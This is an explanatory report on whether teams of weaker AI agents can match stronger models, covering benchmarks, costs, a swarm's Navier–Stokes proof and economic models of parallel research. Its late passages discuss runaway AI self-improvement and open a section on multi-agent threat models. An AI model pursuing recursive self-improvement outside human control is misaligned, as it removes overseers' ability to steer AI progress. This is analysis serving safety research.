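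Other projects show agents combining partial results in a similar way. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes eight copies of Claude 5 Sonnet trying to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They posted lemmas and a warning about a method that didn't work. One agent read five of these messages before its first check, completed the proof on its third check and posted it. All eight then submitted correct proofs, while a single agent and a group of four both failed. This is only one example, but the proof checker made it clear which results were safe to use.

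*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that trained AI models and could use one another's checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. For nearly 16 hours they read one another's files but left no notes for their teammates and took no checkpoints. After a notice prompted them to share, one agent took a teammate's checkpoint within a minute. Of the last 32 checkpoints, 28 built on training by all four agents.

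Park and colleagues compared teams against more copies of the same model rather than a stronger one. They mention that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, where the team of five Sonnet 4.6 copies solved 8% of games. Communication multiplied the weaker model's success rate but left it far below the stronger model's.

### When communication pays

Reliable feedback appears to matter most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is an improvement, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Feedback from another AI model may not be good enough. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) analyzed a system that worked on an open mathematical problem for 186 hours and stored useful lemmas for later attempts. Three language models judged each proof, and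 one approved three supposed solutions that another rejected. The system also took 24 of its 93 stored lemmas from arguments the judges had rejected, and dropped the explanation of what was wrong with those arguments. A later agent could build on a mistake the system had already caught.

The parts also have to fit together. *Prove2Me (2026)* describes agents that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. Without a shared plan, several agents wrote out the same lemma in incompatible ways, so no agent could use another's version. Agreeing beforehand on the exact statement of each important lemma solved the problem. Mieczkowski and colleagues' fixed assignments similarly kept agents from editing the same file.

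Finally, a team can help only where a single agent falls short, and this is becoming less common. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's recent models build whole programs, either alone or with up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

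Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they made the system check its work more thoroughly. On one such task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to examine the original program's behavior first, GPT-5.6 Sol alone passed 75%, at a fraction of the cost of using subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points.

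Teams can still outperform a single agent when the budget is very large. Lyu and colleagues also ran agents on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. On one of them, a program that displays the differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost. The single agent had put nearly all its code in one file and kept making small changes to it, while the team had divided the program into modules. Where the single agent wrote modules itself, the team's lead was small or disappeared.

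## Have teams of a weaker model beaten a stronger one at equal cost?

Teams of a weaker model have won on some tasks. In the most thorough test so far, published in November 2026, they outscored a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) on four of eight tasks at the same price. But most of these comparisons gave the weaker model an advantage, because the researchers carefully organized its runs and let the stronger model work alone.

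### Many small teams

Wang and colleagues looked for a better way to use a budget of 100 agents. Best-of-N with single agents soon stops improving as agents are added, and so does a single team. Their alternative, parallel agent teams, runs several small teams that don't communicate with one another and keeps the best team's result.

The experiment covered 12 tasks from nine fields, such as locating the source of groundwater pollution, writing fast programs for graphics chips and completing proofs in Lean. A verifier scored every submission. Agents worked for 12 hours on all but one task, and on most tasks they could check their scores as they worked. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with public weights. Each task had about 100 independent runs and ten teams of ten agents.

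| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Groundwater source | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying graph nodes | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Graphics-chip program | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Placing ads on a grid | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |

The last two columns both use 100 agents. Teams of ten won on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. With ten agents in total, the teams' average lead was 10%.

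Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately. One likely reason is that agents copied each other, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. In one nine-agent team, six of the eight other agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. But the evidence on big teams is weak, because each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents and the forum's index no longer showed those agents every post.

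Letting each agent work longer barely helped on the graph task, where the average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two independent agents working six hours each used the same total time as one agent working 12, and the better of the two averaged 57.6. A communicating pair averaged 57.4, so with two agents the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from communication.

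### Against a frontier model at the same price

The frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents worked alone. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two Sol runs. On the eight tasks with at least five Sol runs, Wang and colleagues compared the best of five Sol runs with the best Qwen team the same money could buy.

Teams of Qwen agents beat Sol on four tasks. On the Lean task, eight teams scored 52.0 against Sol's 47.9, and on a geophysics task, four teams scored 29.0 against 19.7. The teams also won on graph classification (86.9 against 84.6) and on a machine-learning task. Sol won on the groundwater, advertising and graphics-chip tasks, and very narrowly on balancing the load between servers. The size of the budget also mattered. On graph classification, a single Sol run scored 83.0, more than any arrangement of Qwen agents for the same price.

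The result depends on how costs are counted. Wang and colleagues charged each Qwen agent about $18 for its share of the GPUs. At list prices per token, most Qwen runs would have been cheaper, and Qwen would have won on six of the eight tasks. Two other choices favored Qwen. The researchers could not tell how much of Sol's input incurred an extra storage fee, so they charged the fee on all new input. They also counted only the cost of the models, which left out the expensive chip each agent had for testing programs on the graphics-chip task. Including those chips would have added most to the costs of the side with more agents.

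Each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the "best of 10 teams" result often reflects one lucky team. The same is true of the best of five Sol runs. All the agents used the same software, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Sol was never tested in teams. Teamwork might have helped Sol less than it helped Qwen. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, teams beat separate agents at every budget on only three of eight tasks. DeepSeek already scored close to the top on easy tasks, so teams had little room to improve. Sol might still have gained a lot from teamwork on hard tasks such as the Lean proofs.

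### Why a manager made these teams worse

These teams had no manager. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested teams managed by an orchestrator. At every budget, the managed teams did worse than both the leaderless teams and separate agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average leaderless team. Workers had to wait for the manager, and a discovery reached the others only if the manager passed it on.

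Leaderless teams developed some organization. On the groundwater task, once one agent began announcing its experiments in advance, 88% of its teammates did the same. But only five of 707 team runs had one agent that gave most of the orders throughout. The researchers studied one of those five closely and found that a teammate spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting for instructions.

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, in which an orchestrator helped most on financial analysis and central checks reduced wasted work. Access to a verifier probably explains much of the difference. Agents in Wang and colleagues' teams could usually test for themselves whether a change had helped, so a manager had little to check and mainly slowed them down. The financial analysis agents had no scores to test their work against, so an orchestrator had to compare and combine their findings.

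### How cheap runs can catch up

The earlier formula for the best of N runs, μ + σ√(2 ln N), explains much of this. If runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that one lands more than u standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). The best of N runs should be near the level that one run in N exceeds, so e^(−u²/2) ≈ 1/N, which gives u ≈ √(2 ln N).

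This approximation is too high for realistic numbers of runs. For 100 runs it gives 3.03 standard deviations, while the exact average is 2.51. The exact averages for 10 and 1,000 runs are 1.54 and 3.24.

Suppose a weak model's runs score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A strong model's runs score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and each costs as much as ten weak runs.

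| Budget, in weak runs | Best weak run | Best strong run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 (10 runs) | 70.0 (1 run) |
| 100 | 75.1 (100 runs) | 74.6 (10 runs) |
| 1,000 | 82.4 (1,000 runs) | 77.5 (100 runs) |

The strong model leads at the smallest budget, the two nearly tie at 100, and the weak model is clearly ahead at 1,000. The weak model overtakes the strong one only because the strong model's scores vary so little. If the strong model's standard deviation were 10, like the weak model's, it would reach 85.4 at a budget of 100 and 95.1 at 1,000, and the weak model would never catch up.

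Sol's scores varied little on most tasks, so extra runs didn't help much, while the best score among several Qwen teams kept rising. Sol's scores varied more on the graphics-chip task, where one run scored 20.2 and Sol stayed ahead.

The example also assumes that the runs are independent, that a verifier can identify the best one, and that scores follow the bell curve even far above the average. The bell-curve assumption often fails. On the graphics-chip task, the formula predicts a score of about 15.5 for the best of 100 Qwen agents, but the best scored 11.8 because results piled up just below a ceiling. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula's prediction for the best of 100 agents was higher than any score an agent achieved. The weak model's lead at 1,000 runs is therefore the least reliable number in the table.

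The same formula applies to teams if a team of ten counts as one run at ten times the cost. On graph classification, the average team scored 27 points more than the average agent. For a budget of 100 agents, the formula predicts 92.1 for the best of ten teams and 81.7 for the best of 100 separate agents, and the measured scores were 95.1 and 81.5. A single team of 100 gains nothing from selection because it is one run. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better.

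### An 8B team against a 32B model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents with different jobs, built from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator passed work to three helpers that searched the web, ran code and read files. The paper compared this team with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which worked alone with the same kinds of tools. The results below are from runs in which the single model or the team's orchestrator reasoned step by step.

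| Test | 8B alone | 8B team | 32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (everyday research with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (math) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team won only on math. The percentages fit a test of 60 questions, so it probably won by 33 right answers to 27, which could easily be luck. Overall, the small team nearly matched a model four times the size.

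Without step-by-step reasoning, the team took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 32.9 seconds for the 32B model on the same hardware. Adding reasoning to the orchestrator increased the team's time by 0.6 seconds.

The team did much better than the 8B model alone on science and math, but the experiment doesn't show that the number of agents was responsible, because the team also kept an organized record of its intermediate results, while a single agent reread its whole history at every step. The helpers' ability hardly mattered. With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the team scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter ones.

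### Did a 27B model beat Fable 5 at coding?

The best-known claim of this kind is that five copies of Qwen3.8-27B beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at programming. It comes from *GVS5H*, short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans" (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026). The method calls the model several times in sequence rather than running five copies side by side. A manager call writes a plan, a worker call lists possible approaches, and further worker calls write and revise the program. Every call starts fresh and reads the plan, notes and current program from shared files. The method allows up to ten rounds, but Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 6.5 calls per problem.

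Gao and colleagues ran each arrangement five times on 100 hard problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The prices are for one run through all 100.

| Model | Single call | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% for $61.11 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% for $18.95 | 92.4% for $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% for $2.73 | 93.0% for $5.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% for $3.41 | 88.0% for $11.71 |
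| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% for $0.41 | 81.2% for $1.50 |

Qwen3.8-27B roughly matched a single Fable 5 call for 22% less money, though its two-point lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.88). Flash-Next also roughly matched a single Fable 5 call, for about a tenth of the price. Luna with a manager matched a single call to Terra, a more expensive model in the same family, at less than half the cost. Even with a manager, Luna remained well behind Fable 5.

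Qwen3.8-27B's savings were small because it wrote so much. Its output tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Fable 5's, but a single Qwen call produced six times as many. Some calls never stopped, including one that repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Limiting each call and saving its work to a file fixed some of these failures. Single calls produced no program in 35 of 500 attempts, and the managed version solved 28 of those, which accounts for 5.6 points of its 25.6-point gain.

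The comparison put Fable 5 at a disadvantage. On 73 of the problems, the managed version could run its program against the sample tests and try again, while Fable 5 had one attempt and no test results. Gao and colleagues never gave Fable 5 a manager because of the cost. When they tried an earlier version of the method on Claude Opus 5, Opus 5's score rose from 88% to 95%, the highest in the paper, though on a single pass. They also didn't compare the manager with independent Qwen attempts checked against the same tests. The managed version cost about as much as two and a half single calls, so some of its gain might have come from the extra attempts.

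Even the ranking depends on a correction to the grading. With LiveCodeBench's own grader, Fable 5 scored 87.4% and the managed Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.4%. Gao and colleagues found that the grader failed correct programs that read their input in a certain way, and that on four problems it accepted only one of several valid answers. Their corrections raised Fable 5 by three points and the managed Qwen by eight, which put Qwen ahead. The corrections seem justified and applied to every model, but they changed the scores by more than the final gap between the two systems.

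*¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) reports an independent reproduction that covered only the first ten problems, with five attempts at each. On average, a rebuilt version of the method solved 9.8 problems, the original version 9.6 and a single Fable 5 call 8.0. This supports the general finding, but ten problems are far too few to measure a two-point difference. The widely quoted price of $0.39 per problem is a median. The 50 runs cost $35.79 in total, or $0.72 each on average, more than the $0.61 that Fable 5 averaged per problem in the original study.

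The two models were also fairly close in ability. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published a coding comparison in September in which Fable 5 scored 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol 84% and Qwen3.8-27B 76%. A result for models this close is weak evidence about how a much weaker model would do.

### Strengthen one agent or add more?

Extra money can pay for more reasoning by one agent or for more agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyzes this choice for yes-or-no questions that agents settle by voting, with no verifier.

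They measure an agent by its edge over chance, which is how often it is right minus how often it is wrong. An agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 10 points. With x times as much computation, its edge is multiplied by x^β, so a small β means that extra computation hardly helps.

An agent can read only a limited number of messages, so a large group has to vote in stages. Suppose agents vote in groups of three, the groups' verdicts go into another vote of three, and so on. If three independent agents are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 57.5% of the time, which raises the edge (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong) from 10 points to 15. Each added stage uses three times as many agents and multiplies a small edge by 1.5, so with N agents the edge grows as N^s, where s = ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37.

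If N agents share a budget B equally, each one receives B/N. The group's edge is then proportional to

(B/N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s − β)

Adding agents is better than giving a single agent more computation only if s is greater than β. With independent agents in groups of three, ten times as many agents multiply the edge by about 2.3, so adding agents is the better choice if ten times the computation would multiply a single agent's edge by less than that.

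Shared mistakes lower s. If the three agents all vote the same way half the time, each level multiplies the edge by only 1.25, and s falls to 0.20. For the correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 that other researchers found among copies of small models, s would be about 0.17 to 0.24. Adding voters would then be the better use of computation only if a tenfold increase in computation multiplied one agent's edge by less than about 1.5 to 1.7.

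Poor communication can make a team do worse than a single agent. If only 60% of the edge survives each message, each level multiplies the edge by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so it shrinks at every level and a deep tree does little better than guessing. The "phase transition" is the sudden change from growth to decline when this multiplier falls below one.

Liu and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations that used the theory's assumptions, so the predictions still need testing on real models. The growth formulas apply only while the edge is small. "Strengthening" here means giving the same model more computation, so someone choosing between two models would have to measure how much edge each one gives for its price.

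### Strong planners and cheap workers

An operator can also mix models. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), the coding company Cursor describes how its swarm rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. Planner agents divided the work, and worker agents wrote the code. Lin reports that every combination of models reached similar quality on a hidden set of database tests. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs.

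| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Replacing Fable 5 with Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, for the workers cut the cost by 89%. The workers usually produced more than 90% of the tokens, so their price mattered most. In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 in total, and the planner accounted for two thirds of the bill. Lin also thinks that separating the roles helps the agents, because a planner that never writes code can keep track of the whole project.

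This is a company's account of its own product on one task. None of the listed runs used Composer 2.5 for both roles, so the results don't show that the swarm needed a strong planner. None used a single agent, either. The test may also have been too easy to show differences in quality between the models. *Harness > Model* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, another software company, states that all four main configurations passed every test.

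A stronger model can instead combine the agents' answers at the end. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had eight agents research a question separately. Another agent, AggAgent, then compared their answers, searched the records of their work for evidence and wrote a final answer. AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, because it read only the parts of the records it needed.

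Eight runs of the small model GLM-4.7-Flash, combined by the same model, outscored one run of the larger MiniMax-M2.5, but not at equal cost. Across six benchmarks, the combined runs averaged 47.9, compared with 44.0 for the MiniMax run and 30.0 for a single GLM run. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Lee and colleagues' figures imply that the eight GLM runs cost at least 31 cents in search and page-visit fees alone. A complete MiniMax run cost at most about 9 cents. Search fees are the same for both models, so a cheap model loses much of its price advantage on tasks that need many searches.

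When MiniMax-M2.5 combined the eight GLM runs instead, the average rose further. On one benchmark, it solved more questions than the eight runs had solved between them, so it must have solved some that all eight got wrong. Lee and colleagues found that AggAgent sometimes pieced together a correct answer from partial evidence in several failed runs. Unlike the student teams, this system achieved an assembly bonus in the strict sense, although some of it may come from MiniMax's own ability.

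## Do thousands of copies solve harder problems or only work faster?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that such a flow can break down even when the external force on it is smooth, which settles the problem as the institute had worded it.

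According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the swarm's agents worked in separate groups and could message others in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to take different approaches, then used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group for new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it.

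The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on this problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents did most of their work separately. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the computation cost several million dollars.

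### Why the proof doesn't settle the question

The agents ran an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they switched to a better version partway through. The number of agents and the strength of the model both increased. A hundred copies of the new model might also have found the proof, and 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra might have failed. OpenAI reported no attempt with fewer agents or a weaker model in its announcement.

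The closest available comparison is a result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents running the internal model took about 50 hours to prove that these flows can also break down, even with no external force. That is about 5,000 hours of agent time. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours, or about 176 times as much. But the two problems are different, and OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution to start from. Still, the Euler result shows that fewer than 100 agents can solve an important open problem if the model is strong enough.

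People had also brought the Navier–Stokes problem much closer to a solution. Quanta Magazine credits this progress to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who found a way to combine an infinite sequence of smooth flows into one that breaks down. Their method still needed an external force that wasn't smooth, and the AI proof removed that defect. OpenAI tried its agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem but announced a solution to only this one. However, it moved agents off the others once the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look most promising.

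Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just solved a related Euler problem with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

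One agent would need about 100 years to put in the swarm's 880,000 hours of work. Even if the swarm only saved time, a problem that takes one copy a century is one that a single copy can't solve in practice. Working faster can therefore mean solving harder problems, so it is useful to compare how far a swarm and a single copy each get before a deadline.

### The argument that agents mostly buy speed

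The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that extra copies usually don't solve much harder problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that extra agents finish many tasks sooner, but argues that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

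Naam charts the gains measured in experiments alongside those assumed in studies that predict explosive self-improvement by AI. The measured gains are much smaller on a chart that goes up to 100 agents, and orders of magnitude smaller on one that extends the curves to a billion.

The first chart covers only two tenfold increases, and getting from 100 agents to a billion takes seven more. The table uses hypothetical curves, not Naam's data, to show how much the choice of curve matters over that range. As on Naam's second chart, each curve is measured in units of its own gain from one agent to ten.

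| Shape of the curve | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N independent runs, with bell-curve scores | 1.6 | 4 |
| Equal gain from every tenfold increase | 2.0 | 9 |
| Output proportional to N^0.1 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Output proportional to N^0.5 | 4.2 | 14,600 |

At 100 agents, the first three curves are so close together that it would be hard to tell them apart from a few noisy runs, but at a billion, the third is nearly seven times as high as the first. Experiments with 100 agents could still give good evidence against the last curve, which is about twice as high as the others at that size. Such evidence supports Naam's claim that the assumed gains are too big for the tasks tested, but it can't establish what a billion agents would do. There is little data even at 100 agents, as with Wang and colleagues' single teams of that size.

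The choice of unit also hides how large the gains are. If the first ten agents double the output on one task and add only 1% on another, both curves still pass through the same point at ten agents. And a test score has to flatten as it nears 100%, whereas the studies Naam criticizes are about the pace of research, which has no such ceiling.

Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens alone caused the increase, the number of experiments grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.1, like the third curve. But experiments need chips as well as ideas, and researchers use tokens for much else, so these figures are weak evidence of how well agents work together.

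Naam concedes that experimental data is limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the curves. Some small teams have already done more than save time. Park and colleagues' teams of five usually solved a puzzle game that a single agent had failed 64 times.

### What 10,000 researchers are worth

The studies that Naam criticizes come from a tradition in economics that usually models the pace of research as proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda), between zero and one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, a hundred researchers make progress only ten times as fast as one, and 10,000 only a hundred times as fast.

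Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why research differs from manufacturing. Twice the workers and machines can always make twice the goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

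The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for swarms of AI agents. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, by Ord's estimate, ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70. In one of Ord's examples, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each used half as many tokens as the single agent, so they could finish in half the time by working in parallel.

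At this range, the Navier–Stokes swarm of ten thousand agents would have worked like one agent going 81 to 625 times as fast (3^4 to 5^4, since ten thousand is four tenfold increases). A single agent would then have needed between ten months and six years to match 88 hours of the swarm, rather than the century of work above, and would have used between a 120th and a sixteenth of the tokens. This is a rough guess, since it extends the estimate to a far larger swarm than the one in Ord's example and assumes that one agent can keep making progress for years.

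That last assumption matters because Ord's λ measures a swarm by how long a single agent would have to work to do as well. By this measure, a swarm can solve a harder problem only if a single agent could solve it with more time. Sometimes more time hardly helps. On Wang and colleagues' graph task, adding a second agent improved the result far more than giving one agent another six hours. One agent could not have matched even a small group on that task with any reasonable amount of extra time.

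Ord and Naam agree that speed is the main reason to use a swarm, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about what swarms could do for AI research. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made runaway acceleration of AI progress less likely.

### Could the extra researchers multiply themselves?

The runaway acceleration that worries Ord is usually called an intelligence explosion. AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do better research, and progress gets faster and faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether better software alone could cause this, with no new chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

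A simple growth model shows how these two forces compare. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−h)

Here c is a constant, and h measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, steady progress requires the number of researchers to grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of R equals h times the growth rate of A. The historical ratio of software progress to growth in researchers therefore gives λ/h.

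If AI takes over the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − h). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than h, so a low λ alone does not prevent an explosion. With λ = 0.5, each tenfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by 26% if h is 0.4 and lowers it by 21% if h is 0.6.

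Forethought concludes from past data that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies that λ is greater than h. For language models, the most relevant case, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though anything from five to 14 months fits the data. The cost of running models of equal quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought uses a halving time of six months for both.

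The conclusion depends on such choices. Efficiency in image recognition took 15 or 16 months to double, and nearly half the types of algorithm in a broader survey hardly improved over several decades. In an earlier essay, Naam tentatively estimated that the feedback loop was only a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

Forethought also expects two practical obstacles to slow progress. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. These obstacles would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, it argues, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

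### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects to the formula's assumption that enough researchers can produce any pace of progress as long as λ is above zero. With λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then probably repeat the process several times.

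Trammell therefore adds a ceiling. At any moment, research effort is useful only up to the amount that existing methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Trammell calls these methods "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software for running teams of agents also raises it.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

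- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

Part of the ceiling comes from steps that must happen in order, as in Amdahl's law. A training run is a long chain of computations, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten any one of them. The rest comes from coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and learn from one another's results. This is harder for copies because they think alike. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein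 and one Bohr.

Copies also have advantages. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling substantially all at once. Trammell expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI researchers may also become more able over time, which would speed up research without adding copies.

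Trammell agrees with Forethought that automated research will probably cause a technological explosion and doesn't dispute its data, but disagrees about what the data can establish. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back progress before the ceiling did. If so, historical growth rates are weak evidence of where the ceiling is, and Forethought's condition is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

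The ceiling has hardly been studied either, so Trammell's argument identifies a gap in the forecasts but not the size of the resulting delay. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software.

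### How the order of steps limits a swarm

Simulations are a cheaper but less reliable way to study this. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when agents have finished the steps it builds on. A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step is a variation on one in the layer above, and some combine several earlier steps. Steps take longer in deeper layers, from one unit of time at the top to ten at the bottom.

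Chai's settings limit how many agents are useful. The typical task contains about 3,000 units of work, so one agent would need about 3,000 units of time. The longest chain of steps runs through all 17 layers and takes 93.5 units, and no swarm can finish sooner than that. The speed-up therefore can't exceed about 33, whether the swarm has 100 agents or 10,000. More agents could work at once if the same number of steps were arranged in fewer layers, but only one could work at a time if the steps formed a single chain.

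Chai scores a swarm by its coverage, meaning the share of steps it has finished, and by the value of the best step it has found. The difference matters for hard problems because the best results lie deep in the network. Chai based the network's structure on two real searches by AI systems for better ways to train language models and image generators. The best results in these searches came 94% and 92% of the way down, respectively. A swarm can finish hundreds of shallow steps and greatly increase its coverage without getting near the best result.

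In the typical simulated task, reaching a result 94% of the way down requires a chain of steps that takes about 84 units of time. Extra agents can't shorten that chain, and a lone agent that chose the right branch at every step would need the same 84 units. Extra agents help because nobody knows in advance which branch is right, and they can follow many at once.

A search's success also depends on luck in where it begins. Chai gives some networks more promising directions than others, and only about one in six contains a result that scores at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rest, a swarm would never reach that score even if it finished every step. Ten independent attempts would have about an 84% chance of including at least one network with such a result, which is a reason to split a very large swarm into separate groups, as OpenAI did.

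These numbers come from a simulation, which Chai could fit to only two real searches. In the simulation's basic version, an agent always finishes a step if it has enough time. Real agents get stuck, and if a chain contains one step that the model can't do, every copy will stop there.

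## How does the trade-off change threat models?

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and by which route. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers developed most AI safety methods with a single powerful system in mind. If many copies of a weaker model can do the same work as one powerful system, more people gain dangerous abilities. Interactions between agents can also cause harm, even if each agent behaves well alone.

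### Who gains dangerous abilities?

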